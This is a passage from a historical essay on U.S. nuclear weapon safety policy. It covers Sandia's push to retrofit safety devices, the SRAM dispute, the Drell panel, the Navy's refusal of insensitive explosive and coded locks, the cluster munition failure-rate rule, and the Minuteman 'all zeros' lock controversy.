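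In a special assessment ordered by Walske, Jack Hickman, one of Stevens's engineers, found that a single electrical fault could fire the launch circuits of the Sprint missile. The Army corrected that fault, but there was no time to fix some of the others before deployment, so crews had to leave the warhead disconnected until they were about to lower the missile into its silo. The Army accepted the inconvenience because Walske, who had written the safety limit, was still in office and prepared to insist on it.

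The largest gap in Walske's limits was that they applied only to future weapons. He wrote in his letter that he understood they would not make weapons take longer or cost more to develop, which made them easy to accept. But they left out thousands of existing weapons and those already far along in development. The W69, the warhead for the Air Force's short-range attack missile (SRAM), was about two-thirds of the way through development in early 1968 and entered service in 1972 without ENDS.

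### Peurifoy's review and the Fowler letter

Peurifoy became Sandia's director of weapon development in September 1973. By the end of the year he had reviewed the stockpile in light of the new findings and concluded that weapons carried by aircraft needed attention first. He proposed to retrofit four types of bomb with ENDS, and his vice president, Glenn Fowler, agreed.

On February 1, 1974, one of their colleagues presented the plan to Sandia's top managers. Some were indifferent, and two vice presidents, Tom Cook and Al Narath, opposed it. Stevens reports three objections: a retrofit would suggest that Sandia had been imperfect, new weapons would eventually replace the old ones, and the work would take money from more challenging research. Howard, who had created the safety department, apparently took no position, and the opponents won.

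The objection about replacement is stronger than the one about Sandia's reputation. Opening up thousands of old bombs may be a poor use of money if a safer one is due in a few years, but this assumes that the new bomb will arrive.

Fowler and Peurifoy took their case to Major General Ernest Graves, who ran the AEC's military division, but he did not act. On November 15, 1974, Fowler put their concerns in a letter, which Sandia National Laboratories' *Final Development Report for the B61-7 Bomb* reprints. Fowler explained that designers had expected most of these aircraft weapons to stay in storage bunkers apart from occasional short trips, but in the early 1960s the services had begun to keep many of them loaded on alert aircraft, where accidents were more likely. He attached a summary of incidents since 1961 in which electrical faults in aircraft had affected bombs, in some cases moving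 the ready/safe switch. Every aircraft weapon in the stockpile fell short of the accident standards of the time, and so did a version of the B61 bomb that was just entering service.

Fowler wanted the government to retire or retrofit seven types of weapon over the next decade and replace four others. According to Stevens, Sandia also recommended telling the secretary of defense about the risk and limiting alert duty with these weapons to missions that national security absolutely required. Limiting alert duty would have reduced readiness immediately, which probably explains much of the hostility that followed.

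Even Fowler relied heavily on replacement. He wanted to replace four types of weapon, and a planned bomb, the B77, was to take over from three of them. The government canceled the B77 in December 1977 because it cost too much. Livermore blamed ENDS, Sandia's safety system, for the cost and complained that it was pricing new weapons "out of the market". Stevens answers that later reviews attributed the cost to the large number of new technologies throughout the bomb. His group had invented ENDS, so he was not a neutral source.

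### The display and the joint study

Some Pentagon officials called Fowler's message "the Halloween letter" because of the shock it supposedly gave Don Cotter, who now ran the Defense Department's atomic energy office. Cotter had argued for a new safety switch in 1955, when he worked at Sandia. When he and Graves went to see Spray's display of burned and crushed components, they reportedly became so angry that, in Stevens's words, "their comments defied reason".

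Cotter's executive secretary, Colonel Richard Brodie, was more receptive. He soon arranged for the B77 to require insensitive high explosive, and he joined Sandia after leaving the Air Force.

By Stevens's own estimates, Spray and his colleagues had briefed some 2,200 people in about 245 sessions by the middle of 1985, and about 5,000 people by 1990. Only about 800 of the first 2,200 came from outside Sandia, so the display mainly taught Sandia's own staff. This helps explain why it did more for new designs than for weapons already in military hands.

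The main official response to Fowler's letter was a joint study of the whole stockpile, which the Defense Department approved in May 1975. Engineers and officers used a single definition of modern safety to examine weapons from all the services, and they ranked possible accidents by severity and likelihood. Stevens describes the response as mostly delay disguised as a demand for detailed studies, but he also praises the quality of the work. Both judgments are plausible, since the study took time but gave later plans a basis that the services had helped to create.

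Some officials also recognized that safer weapons could protect readiness. An April 1975 policy paper, reprinted by Sandia National Laboratories and apparently from the Pentagon, noted that the accidents at Palomares and Thule had ended airborne alert. It raised the question of what an accidental nuclear explosion would do to the forces still on alert.

Meanwhile, the engineers were losing allies. Congress had abolished the AEC, and in 1977 it abolished the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had pressed for locks on nuclear weapons in NATO. That year Cotter cut the Pentagon's nuclear safety staff from three officers to one. In December, Sandia objected to a switch that bypassed a safety device on a new bomb. The Energy Department's military office then told the laboratory to send its comments through a field office instead of replying directly.

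### Partial repairs

In November 1977 Brodie finished a plan that ranked the stockpile's problems and set dates for fixing them. The Energy Department sent the Pentagon a version of it in September 1978. The program would take eleven years because the factories were busy building new weapons. To save work, the department proposed to modify only the most exposed weapons of some types.

James Wade, Cotter's successor, replied on March 20, 1979, that he supported the goal but gave first priority to safety in new weapons. The table compares Fowler's requests with Wade's answers for some of the main weapons.

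| Weapon | Fowler's request, 1974 | Wade's answer, 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| B28FI bomb | Replace with the B77 | Retrofit from fiscal 1981 |
| B61, early versions | Retire or retrofit | Rebuild from fiscal 1983 |
| B53 bomb | Retire or retrofit | Retrofit, subject to a cost and feasibility review |
| W25, for the Genie air-defense missile | Retire or retrofit | Retrofit, subject to a cost and feasibility review |
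| B57 antisubmarine bomb | Retire or retrofit | Wait for a Navy study |
| W69, for SRAM | Retire or retrofit | Wait for Air Force studies |

Stevens says the Pentagon accepted only two of the proposed retrofit programs. Wade's list has nine entries, but six depended on further reviews or on settling a technical disagreement. The other three covered two weapons, the B28FI and versions of the B61, which fits Stevens's count. The government eventually started only three hardware retrofits, though it dealt with some other weapons by changing where it deployed them or retiring them early.

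The W53, the warhead for the Titan II missile, was one of the undecided cases. In September 1980 a Titan II exploded in its silo near Damascus, Arkansas. The explosion killed an airman and threw the warhead out of the silo, but the warhead did not detonate.

Old weapons were harder to improve partly because the ENDS arming signal comes from the aircraft, so the Air Force could not use a modified bomb properly until it had also modified the aircraft. According to Peurifoy's notes, the Air Force supported new safety devices as long as they required no changes to existing aircraft, no extra work for crews and no Air Force money. Retrofits usually could not meet those conditions, although new bombs often could.

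The journalist Eric Schlosser, who interviewed Peurifoy for *Command and Control* (2013), describes how Peurifoy got around some of these obstacles. Strategic Air Command had finally agreed to put coded locks in its bombs, and Sandia was to build the new cockpit control boxes. Peurifoy quietly had the engineers include the equipment that produced the ENDS signal. He also refused to approve the release of any new weapon that lacked the modern safety devices.

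He had no such power over weapons already in service. In 1981 Sandia's president expected the first B28FI retrofit kits to reach the Air Force in April 1983, after funding problems had already caused a one-year delay. Schlosser reports that the retrofits began in 1984 and stopped a year later because the money ran out. He also cites a government estimate of $360 million to retrofit the Air Force's two most widely used bombs.

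### The SRAM dispute, 1988–1990

SRAM let a bomber destroy air defenses before flying past them. Strategic Air Command kept about 1,000 of these missiles on alert bombers in the late 1980s, according to Schlosser. In September 1980, a B-52 loaded with SRAMs caught fire at Grand Forks Air Force Base in North Dakota, but the wind blew the flames away from the weapons. Roger Batzel, the director of Livermore, later told a closed Senate hearing that if the wind had blown the other way, the result could have been worse than the Chernobyl disaster.

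Fowler's 1974 letter had included the missile, and in 1978 the Energy Department had proposed modifying its warhead. Wade postponed a decision until the Air Force had finished two studies, one of them on a possible new missile, which never entered service.

In 1988 the Energy Department asked Gordon Moe to lead a review of how it managed weapon safety. Moe, a former Sandia engineer and White House adviser, was by then a private consultant, so neither the laboratories nor the services could easily punish him for what he wrote. His panel used SRAM as a case study of bad management and concluded that "attention to safety has waned".

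Moe's report led to more change than he later suggested, although the missiles stayed on alert. He recalled that he briefed officials throughout the government and that little happened, but the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990) credits his panel and an earlier presidential group with several reforms, including a new safety committee that served both departments.

The breakthrough came when Senator John Glenn visited Sandia in the spring of 1989. Peurifoy gave him a 30-minute briefing that included a picture of the Grand Forks fire, a list of the officials who had already heard the engineers' case, and Moe's study. Glenn asked what Energy Secretary James Watkins thought about it. Peurifoy said that Watkins didn't know about it. Glenn was due to travel with Watkins the following week and promised to raise the matter.

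Watkins called Moe in for a briefing. Moe remembers that Watkins's staff wanted him to soften the presentation and that he refused. Watkins was alarmed and spoke to Defense Secretary Dick Cheney, but the immediate result was another study. Sandia's leadership was still cautious. Its departing president, Irwin Welber, signed a letter supporting the engineers' concerns but softened the wording and addressed it to a lower-ranking official to preserve good relations with the Energy Department.

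The two departments also fought over what to tell President Bush. Energy Department officials wanted to describe SRAM's problems in their annual safety report to him. The Pentagon objected, and the report was held up for more than three months, according to R. Jeffrey Smith of the *Washington Post*. Watkins used the dispute to get the Pentagon to accept a new safety review committee under his department's control.

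In May 1990 Watkins and the laboratory directors testified at hearings of the armed services committees of both houses. Later that month the *Post* published a series by Smith on nuclear weapon safety, which covered the dispute over SRAM. In June Cheney ordered the missiles off alert until experts had reviewed their safety, and in December he made the order permanent.

### The Drell panel

Both armed services committees also wanted an independent review of the whole stockpile. The House committee appointed three physicists, Sidney Drell, John Foster and Charles Townes. Foster had directed Livermore and later served as a senior Pentagon official, so the military services could not dismiss the panel as outsiders.

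The panel began with praise, noting that no American weapon had ever produced an accidental nuclear yield and that no accident had scattered plutonium from one since airborne alert ended in 1968. But the House Armed Services Committee also reported that "serious issues that had been known for at least a decade" had not been addressed. Many older weapons did not meet current design standards because the government had prioritized building new ones. The panel traced that policy to Wade's letter of March 1979.

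The panel called for ENDS in every weapon. It also called for insensitive high explosive and fire-resistant cores in all bombs and cruise missiles carried by aircraft. It found no technical reason to delay these changes in existing weapons. The panel proposed "red teams" to challenge the safety of each weapon. If a red team could not settle a disagreement with the designers, it could take the matter to the secretaries of defense and energy. Fowler and Peurifoy had spent years trying to find the right person to brief.

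The panel also recommended reversing the idea of "no premium for safer" by having the laboratories compete to design warheads that were "as safe as physically possible". Military officials would then decide whether they could accept the extra weight, lower yield or other disadvantages. Under the old system, the services stated what they needed and the designers made the result safe enough. The new approach would show decision-makers how much more safety they could have and what they would give up for it.

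### Who deserves the credit

The engineers improved safety most in new weapons, where they needed little help from Congress or the press. They developed Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety (ENDS) before any politician asked for it, and Peurifoy used his authority to make sure designers included it.

With SRAM, the engineers supplied evidence but could not force a decision. The basic technical complaint in 1990 was the one Fowler had made in 1974. Because Peurifoy persisted, the evidence was ready when Glenn visited, but the visit was partly luck. Glenn got the case to Watkins, a cabinet secretary who shared responsibility for the weapons but did not command the forces that used them, and Watkins still could not get the missiles off alert for about a year. Cheney acted within weeks of the hearings and newspaper stories, so public pressure probably mattered a great deal. The stories grew out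 of a leak, however, so somebody with inside knowledge helped create that pressure.

The end of the Cold War also made Cheney's decision much easier. By June 1990 the Berlin Wall had been open for seven months and a Soviet surprise attack looked unlikely, so the lost readiness mattered less than it would have in 1974 or 1979. In September 1991 President Bush took all strategic bombers off alert. SRAM would have come off alert then even if nobody had complained about it, so the campaign shortened the missile's time on alert by about 15 months.

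## Where range, readiness or wartime need outweighed safety

The Drell panel, the three physicists who reviewed the stockpile for the House Armed Services Committee in 1990, was also worried about the W88, which had only just entered service as a warhead for the Navy's Trident II submarine missile. It had modern electrical safety but no insensitive high explosive (IHE), which is much harder to set off by accident than ordinary explosive but heavier for the same effect. The Navy had turned down IHE for the W88 even though it was available, whereas most of the old bombs that Sandia's engineers wanted to rebuild dated from before the safety features they lacked.

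### The W88's ordinary explosive

The Navy made its choice in 1983, four years after the first weapons with IHE entered service. The Senate Armed Services Committee had "strongly recommended" IHE for all future nuclear weapons in 1978. In 1983 the Energy and Defense Departments agreed to use it in new weapons unless the design or military requirements made the older explosive necessary.

Drell, Foster and Townes (1990), in *Nuclear Warhead Safety*, give figures for the difference. Ordinary explosive can detonate if it hits something at about 100 miles per hour, while IHE needs an impact at 1,200 to 1,300. But a pound of IHE holds only about two-thirds as much energy. The Navy wanted the Trident II to reach its maximum range with a full load of eight W88s. With IHE, it would have had to choose one of three sacrifices:

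- a modest cut in the yield of each warhead;
- a loss of perhaps 10 percent of the missile's range;
- seven warheads on each missile instead of eight.

On a submarine with 24 missiles, the third choice would have reduced the load from 192 warheads to 168. The loss of range would have cut the area of water from which a submarine could hit a given target by roughly a fifth, because that area varies with the square of the range. The exact figure depends on the coastlines. A smaller patrol area would have made the submarines easier to find.

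The Navy also thought it would gain little in return. Officials in 1983 judged the safety advantage minor "to the point of insignificance", because submarines spend their patrols far from towns and the Navy handles their missiles at a few guarded bases. That was reasonable when comparing submarines with bombers, which had crashed on land with their weapons aboard. But submarines also come into port, and one of the two Trident bases is about 20 miles from Seattle. The panel estimated that cleaning up after an explosion that scattered plutonium would cost at least half a billion dollars.

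### Eight warheads around a rocket motor

The missile's shape made the choice of explosive more important. To fit three stages into the space available in a submarine, designers ran the third-stage motor up through the platform that carries the warheads, so the warheads sit in a ring around the motor instead of on top of it.

That motor contains a high-energy propellant that can detonate. Another propellant that burns but is very hard to detonate was available. Using it in the third stage alone would have shortened the range by 100 to 150 nautical miles, less than 4 percent. Using it in all three stages would have shortened the range by 8 percent, according to the AAAS and Union of Concerned Scientists' *Workshop on U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety and Security* (2013), a summary of a meeting of weapon scientists, officials and outside experts.

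The panel worried about an accident while a crew was loading a missile. If the third-stage motor detonated, its fragments could strike the warheads from the side and set off their explosive, scattering plutonium. The fragments might also hit one warhead at several points at once. One-point safety limits the nuclear yield only when the explosive goes off at a single point, so the panel could not rule out a larger yield.

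The panel complained that the Navy had built the missile without the data needed to estimate the risk of such an accident, though it did not claim that one was likely. It also saw a good opportunity to reconsider, because the government had closed Rocky Flats, the Colorado plant that made the plutonium cores, and W88 production had stopped. The panel asked for an urgent review of whether to continue with the existing design or use the pause to develop a safer one.

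It argued that future arms treaties would probably leave fewer warheads on each missile, and that with this lighter load, a Trident II with insensitive high explosive (IHE), the safer propellant and a fire-resistant core could fly farther than the existing missile did. The loss of range therefore depended on the requirement to carry eight warheads.

A 1984 Pentagon directive, quoted by the House Armed Services Committee, called for "maximum safety consistent with operational requirements". Under that rule, whoever wrote the operational requirements also decided how much safety was possible.

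### How many nuclear tests a safer warhead needed

Changing the explosive meant designing what was in effect a new warhead and testing it underground. The number of tests mattered politically because, as von Hippel explains, the end of the Cold War had made warhead safety the laboratories' leading argument against a test ban. If the safety work required only a few tests, the government could finish it and then sign a treaty.

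Ray Kidder, the Livermore physicist who favored a ban, made the best-known estimate. His *Assessment of the Safety of U.S. Nuclear Weapons* (Kidder, July 1991) graded the country's warheads from A to D. The W88 got a C because it had neither IHE nor a fire-resistant core, and so did the W76, the warhead of the older Trident I missile. Kidder objected that the Drell panel had largely overlooked the W76, which also sat around a detonable motor and was deployed by the Navy in far greater numbers.

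Kidder assumed an average of six tests for each type of warhead that needed insensitive high explosive (IHE). The total number of tests then depended mostly on how many old weapons the government retired first.

| Warheads to receive IHE | Kidder's estimate of nuclear tests |
|---|---|
| All 13 types without it, under the existing retirement schedule | about 80 |
| Only the Minuteman III and two Trident warheads, after faster retirements | about 20 |
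| The same three, with existing designs replacing two of them | about 10 |
| The same three, revised in December 1991 | 11–13 |
| Minuteman III and Trident II only, revised in December 1991 | 6–8 |

Kidder's often-quoted range of 10 to 20 tests comes from the two middle rows for July. The lower figure assumed that the W87 warhead, from the Air Force's MX missile, could replace the one on Minuteman III. It also assumed that the nuclear parts of the W89, then in development for a new bomber missile, could go into the W88.

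In the December update, Kidder counted the tests for each replacement separately and allowed only three spare tests for the whole program. This was optimistic, because laboratories had been confident about the W52 warhead's new explosive until a test gave a fraction of the expected yield. Still, even twice as many tests would have been far fewer than 80.

In 1992 Congress passed a law that stopped nuclear testing for nine months and then allowed up to 15 tests by September 1996, mostly to add safety features. In *Nuclear Testing and the 1992 Moratorium*, a study for the Navy's operations staff, Marsh (1993) points out that the tests could be only for warheads that would still be in the active stockpile in 1996. A military service therefore had to commit to deploying a safer warhead before the laboratories could test it. No service made that commitment, and in July 1993 President Clinton extended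 the halt.

### Why officials decided the W88 was safe enough

On the panel's advice, the Navy had meanwhile adopted a cheap way to prevent the accident that worried the panel most. It had been attaching the warheads before loading a missile into the submarine, but it began to lower the missile into its tube first and attach the warheads afterwards. A dropped missile might still explode, but it would have no warheads around the motor.

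Marsh judged that this change had addressed most of the concerns about the W88. Kidder agreed that it removed the danger during loading, but wrote that it did not make up for the lack of insensitive high explosive (IHE). The warheads still had to travel by road and sit beside the motor once aboard.

Greg Mello's *No Design Changes Are Warranted* (1995) collects the testimony officials gave when they rejected design changes. Robert Barker, the Pentagon's senior official for atomic energy, told the Senate in March 1992 that a review of all the nuclear missiles had found too little evidence to justify changing their warheads or propellants. In May 1993 John Deutch, another senior Pentagon official, said that putting insensitive high explosive (IHE) in the W88 warhead would cost more than $3 billion and was not worth it. Rear Admiral John Mitchell, who ran the Navy's missile programs, told senators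 there would be "no gain in safety".

Mello wrote for a group that opposed new warhead work, so he had reason to collect statements that the existing weapons were safe. Deutch's claim about cost is plausible because the new loading procedure had already removed much of the benefit, but Mitchell's claim is hard to believe because IHE would also protect a warhead in a road accident.

The Navy's best support came from two of its likeliest critics, Sidney Drell and Robert Peurifoy, who had spent years pressing for safer weapons at Sandia. They later wrote that the government should leave the nuclear parts of its warheads alone. If the Tridents still seemed unsafe, the Navy could shield the third-stage motor, change its propellant, or remove the motor and carry four warheads to the same range. Drell and Peurifoy thought that stronger worldwide measures against the spread of nuclear weapons would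 improve nuclear safety more than further changes to part of the American force, and they warned that continued testing might hinder those measures. They did not dismiss insensitive high explosive (IHE) as useless, but adopting it would now require a return to testing.

Retirements also reduced the risk. In September 1991 President Bush took the bombers off alert and withdrew the Army's nuclear artillery shells and short-range missiles, which removed many weapons without IHE from the places where an accident was most likely. But some retirements that officials counted on never happened. Mello expected the W78, a Minuteman III warhead without IHE, to leave the stockpile soon, and it is still in service.

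### The explosive in current and future warheads

The Navy has since had two chances to reconsider. The first was a program to rebuild the W76, the most numerous warhead in the American force. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that builds the warheads, wanted insensitive high explosive (IHE) in every weapon. Using IHE would have saved the NNSA money and time, because technicians at its Pantex plant in Texas must use one of a few special bunkers to take apart warheads that contain ordinary explosive, and a shortage of these bunkers had delayed work.

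The Navy argued that its warheads faced fewer risks than the Air Force's bombs and, according to AAAS and the Union of Concerned Scientists, refused to allow a switch to insensitive high explosive (IHE). The warheads were rebuilt without it and are supposed to last another 30 years. The agency that would have benefited from IHE could not require the Navy to accept the loss of performance.

The other opportunity was the W88 itself. In 2015 a joint council of the Defense and Energy Departments told Los Alamos National Laboratory to replace the warhead's aging explosive during an upgrade already planned. NNSA (2025) announced in December that it had finished the last upgraded warhead. The new explosive is again the conventional kind. Although the engineers had the warheads open anyway, switching to IHE would have required a different fission trigger, which the laboratory would have had to certify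 without a nuclear test.

The W87-1, which will replace the W78 on the Air Force's new Sentinel missile, will have IHE. NNSA (2023) plans to certify it without nuclear testing by relying on parts the laboratories have already tested, and expects the first one between fiscal 2030 and 2032. The Navy's planned W93 is also due to have IHE, according to The Washington Times (2024). Los Alamos National Laboratory reports that the study of the W93's design options ended in March 2025, and the first W93 should follow in the early to mid-2030s.

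The Navy can now accept IHE largely because it no longer loads its missiles to capacity. Physics Today's *Take your pick: a new warhead or a new program of record* explains that each Trident II now carries four or five warheads, which leaves room for a bulkier design. The Drell panel predicted this in 1990. If the W93 stays on schedule, the first American submarine warhead with IHE will appear about 50 years after the Navy rejected the explosive.

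### Submarine missiles without coded locks

The Navy also kept its submarine missiles free of permissive action links (PALs), the coded locks that Kennedy ordered for nuclear weapons in Europe. In 1990 the Drell panel noted that the authority to launch had to come from outside the submarine, but that the crew could physically launch without any outside information.

The Navy's main argument against locks was that a submarine might not receive a usable unlock code. A missile submarine has to be able to strike back after an attack that may have destroyed Washington and most of the Navy's transmitters. While hidden, it depends largely on very-low-frequency radio, which reaches only a little way into seawater and carries data slowly. It avoids transmitting because that could reveal its position. If a code arrived garbled, the captain could not safely ask for it again, and headquarters would not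 know anything had gone wrong. A lock might also have given the Soviet Union one more reason to attack the transmitters.

This was a stronger version of the objection General Lemnitzer had raised about locks in Europe, but it had the same weakness. A crew that followed its orders would wait for a message anyway, and that message could include the code. The remaining risk was that the code would be lost on the way, or that the people who held it would die before sending it.

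The Navy's other argument was that the crew already served the purpose of a lock. Officers had to check a launch message against sealed codes, and more than one had to agree it was genuine. The captain and the weapons officer controlled separate firing steps, and many other sailors had to prepare the boat and its missiles. No thief or allied soldier could easily reach a missile under the sea, so the fears that had led Congress to want locks in Europe hardly applied.

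These procedures protected well against one deranged officer but less well against a captain who persuaded the crew that a false order was real. They could also have technical gaps, like the one Richard Shay found in the protection of the Polaris launch circuits in 1970.

Land-based missiles have an additional check. According to AAAS and the Union of Concerned Scientists, a Minuteman crew needs an enabling code, crews in two separate launch centers must turn their keys, and other centers in the squadron can see a launch attempt and block it. A submarine on patrol has nobody nearby who could intervene.

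The Drell panel praised the Navy's care but suggested reconsidering whether crews should still be able to launch without outside information. A Pentagon commission under former UN ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick then reviewed the safeguards against unauthorized launch. The Clinton administration's 1994 nuclear policy review committed the Navy to coded controls on all Trident submarines by 1997. According to Bruce Blair, a former Air Force launch officer who studied nuclear command, a key needed to fire the missiles stays in a safe on board, and the crew gets the combination only with the launch order.

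In 1995 Mello called the planned device a PAL, but it differs from the locks in Europe. It locks the submarine's launch system and not each warhead, so it restrains the crew but would not stop a thief who got hold of a warhead on shore. It also answers most of the old objection about communications, because the combination comes in a message that the submarine would have to receive anyway. The Navy could have adopted a similar arrangement decades earlier. It probably did so in the 1990s because a surprise attack on Washington had come to seem remote, which made the remaining risk of a lost code easier to accept. (Britain has not added such a control to its own submarines.)

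### The 1 percent rule for cluster munitions

Cluster munitions open in the air and scatter dozens or hundreds of small explosives, called submunitions, over a wide area. Some do not explode when they land and can kill people who find them years later. The Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2019) cites a Red Cross estimate that 9 million to 27 million unexploded submunitions remained in Laos after the Vietnam War. They have caused more than 10,000 civilian casualties.

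A more reliable fuze on a cluster munition helps both the soldier who fires it and the farmer who later plows the field, because duds left in the ground can still explode. This should have made a safety standard easier to accept than it was for nuclear weapons, where a safety switch can cause a dud. But the United States already owned a large stock of cluster munitions that could not meet such a standard.

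In June 2008 Defense Secretary Robert Gates ordered that, after 2018, American forces could use only cluster munitions that left no more than 1 percent of their submunitions unexploded. Until then, using munitions that left more required a senior commander's approval. The Defense Department's *New Cluster Bomb Policy Aims to Reduce Collateral Damage* (2008) presented the rule as a way to protect civilians. The rule was also a response to a treaty banning most cluster munitions, which more than 100 countries had agreed to a few weeks earlier. The United States had stayed away from the talks and argued that better technology could solve the problem.

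Estimates of how often submunitions fail vary greatly. American and British forces used an estimated 1.8 million to 2 million submunitions in the first three weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The table applies the different failure rates to that number.

| Failure rate | Who gives it | Unexploded submunitions in Iraq at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | The 2008 policy's limit | 18,000–20,000 |
| 2–5% | Some manufacturers | 36,000–100,000 |
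| 10–30% | Mine-clearance specialists | 180,000–600,000 |

Manufacturers have an interest in reporting low failure rates, but part of the gap between their figures and those from the battlefield may reflect a real difference in performance. Submunitions fail more often when they are old, land in mud or catch in trees, so a fuze that meets the limit on a firm test range could miss it badly on a battlefield. Even submunitions that met the 1 percent limit would have left thousands of duds in Iraq.

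On November 30, 2017, 13 months before the rule was due to take full effect, Deputy Defense Secretary Patrick Shanahan replaced it. Commanders may now approve the use of the old munitions in extreme situations, and the services can keep them, with no deadline, until they have enough better ones. New cluster munitions must still meet the 1 percent limit or have "advanced features" that reduce the danger from duds.

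Shanahan's reasons were mostly about military competition. Cluster munitions can hit massed troops and targets whose exact position is unknown, and he and the American commander in the Pacific argued that the United States needed them for a possible war with North Korea. The Federation of American Scientists' *Reversing Course, DoD Will Retain Cluster Munitions* quotes him as writing that the country must not lose its "competitive advantage" over potential enemies. A Pentagon spokesman, Tom Crosson, told Inside Defense that giving up the stocks would create a "critical capability gap" and risk more military and civilian deaths. The argument about civilians has some basis, since an army without cluster munitions might fire many more ordinary shells, but those shells would leave fewer explosives behind.

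Crosson also said that the military had been unable to produce cluster bombs that met the limit and did not know how long it would take, according to the news report *Pentagon puts off planned ban on use of cluster bombs*. Gates had set a date without having a weapon that could replace the old stock. But the Pentagon was partly responsible for the delay, as Shanahan acknowledged in his memorandum that several years of budgets had "under-invested" in replacements. The Army had developed a guided rocket that scatters solid metal fragments and leaves no submunitions, so progress was possible for at least some targets.

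In 2008 the Pentagon called the 1 percent requirement "unwaiverable". Commanders could not waive it, but the department could still replace its own rule with a memorandum. After the reversal, Pentagon officials told Human Rights Watch that the deadline for removing the old weapons had been "an aspirational goal".

The Biden administration left Shanahan's policy in place. In July 2023 it began sending cluster artillery shells to Ukraine, which was running short of ordinary shells in its war with Russia. To do so, President Biden waived a congressional restriction on exporting cluster munitions with failure rates above 1 percent. Pentagon officials said the shells failed no more than 2.35 percent of the time, more than twice the limit in the 2008 policy. In March 2025 Lithuania, which borders Russian territory, became the first country to leave the treaty banning cluster munitions.

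### Why the refusals lasted

The Navy could state exactly how much range or how many warheads it would lose by using insensitive high explosive (IHE), while nobody could say how likely a loading accident was. That gave the Navy an advantage in any argument about whether the safer explosive was worthwhile. But an organization can also refuse a feature without being able to measure the loss. The Navy resisted coded locks on its submarines for three decades because of a plausible story about a lost message, though it had no comparable figure for the locks' effect.

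Who controlled the decision mattered more. The Navy made the final decision on the explosive in its warheads, and the Pentagon could cancel its own rule on cluster munitions. Officers had objected to locks on nuclear weapons in Europe for much the same reasons as the Navy did, but Kennedy overruled them. He also had a working lock before he set a schedule, whereas Gates set the cluster munitions deadline first and left the technology to be funded in later budgets.

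Users with a veto were still more willing to accept safety features that required little sacrifice. The Navy accepted modern electrical safety in the W88 and changed how it loaded missiles soon after the Drell panel suggested it, and neither step reduced range. The loading change then weakened the case for the expensive change in explosive. That was reasonable if the remaining risk was small, but the loading change also removed much of the pressure to find out how small the risk was.

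Military competition seems to have affected the timing of all three decisions. Coded controls reached the submarines after the Cold War ended, and IHE became acceptable to the Navy once its missiles had spare capacity. Gates issued the cluster-munition rule while American forces were fighting insurgents, against whom they had little use for such weapons, and Shanahan withdrew it when the Pentagon was again preparing to fight large armies.

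## Safeguards that were fitted but not used

The Navy refused coded locks and insensitive explosive openly, so Congress and the Drell panel could debate its decisions. When a service accepts a safeguard and then works around it, outsiders may not find out for years. The best-known alleged case is the Minuteman missile, whose crews are said to have kept its lock set to eight zeros. The evidence is stronger than the Air Force has admitted, but it supports a somewhat different account from the popular one.

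### A lock for Minuteman

The U.S. Air Force keeps its long-range Minuteman missiles in silos in the countryside. Two officers in an underground launch center control ten of them. In 1961, before the first missiles were ready, the Air Force asked a committee under James Fletcher, an aerospace executive, to study how to prevent accidental or unauthorized launches.

The U.S. Air Force's *Fletcher Committee Report* (1961) judged the problem severe enough to need more than the existing safeguards. It recommended a "launch enable system" that would keep every missile disabled until an enabling order arrived over the main alert network, in a version that the Air Force could build into the first missiles and easily retrofit. The committee also complained that crews at the launch centers and silos handled codes differently, and it believed that the Air Force could have included all these safety features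 two or three years earlier.

Civilian officials were slower to decide whether Minuteman should have a permissive action link (PAL). The locks that Kennedy ordered in June 1962 were for weapons assigned to NATO. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (August 1963) put off any decision until officials had considered a feasibility report. The online library The President and the Bomb lists no later decision, though it holds only a small sample of the records.

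Popular versions of the story often confuse the locks set to all zeros with those of the NATO program. Commonplace Facts' *USA Nuclear Launch Code 00000000* (2020), for example, claims that the military had carried out Kennedy's order by September 1962 for $23 million, and then presents the zeros as the code for those locks. The $23 million was for the NATO program, whose first installations were not due until October.

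### Blair's evidence and the Air Force's denial

Bruce Blair was a Minuteman launch officer in Montana in the early 1970s. His crew controlled ten missiles and could take over 40 more, according to the National Park Service's *Bruce Blair*. In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004), Blair wrote that Strategic Air Command had installed the locks but quietly set them all to zero, because it worried less about an unauthorized launch than about a lock getting in the way of a wartime order. The checklist told crews to make sure nobody had dialed in another digit by accident.

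Blair had recently asked Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, about the locks. McNamara said he had personally seen to their installation. When Blair told him about the zeros, he asked, "Who the hell authorized that?"

The House Armed Services Committee later asked the Air Force whether the story was true. The reply, reported in Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014), was that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman missile.

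Blair (2015) responded with evidence from crew manuals. Under a manual from June 1973, officers were to keep the code switches at 00000000 in normal conditions, and the launch checklist had no step for entering anything else. A manual from March 1978 added a step for entering an unlock code. Blair found no mention of such a code in earlier manuals going back to 1962.

Blair's best evidence is Strategic Air Command's own history for 1977. Its historians wrote that the command needed to end each launch center's "independent launch capability" by removing the enabling code from the center. New panels would work only with a code sent in the launch order. Blair complains that the Air Force described this procedure to Congress without mentioning that it had begun only in 1977.

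According to the command's history, the crew already had everything it needed to enable the missiles before the change, so the enabling step could not stop officers who decided to act without orders. Other protections remained, including the requirement that a second launch center normally take part.

The Air Force's denial may be literally true but misleading. Blair quotes a passage from the 1973 manual in which turning a switch made a "secure code" available to the panel that controlled the missiles. The zeros may therefore have been a setting that released a secret code stored in the equipment, rather than the code itself. If so, the crew could still release the code whenever it liked.

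The documents do not show that Strategic Air Command disobeyed an order, and they do not identify who chose the zeros or when. If the old panel had been a complete lock, the command could have activated it by setting new digits and keeping them secret. It installed new panels instead, which suggests that the old one was never complete. McNamara, speaking four decades later, may have confused the old panel with the locks in Europe.

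The locks in Europe were mainly meant to protect weapons that might be captured, but that does not fully explain the locks on Minuteman. A contributor to the Cryptography mailing list was not surprised by the zeros because, in their view, the locks were meant to guard against capture, not to restrain American launch officers. However, Wiesner's 1962 memorandum had listed unauthorized use by American forces among the dangers, and Strategic Air Command installed its new panels specifically to prevent an unauthorized launch.

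### Why the crews finally got a real code

In 2004 Blair linked the change to his own efforts. After leaving the Air Force in 1974, he pressed for working locks by writing to the service and lobbying through Congress. In 1977, the year the locks came into use, he and Garry Brewer published an article about terrorists seizing nuclear weapons.

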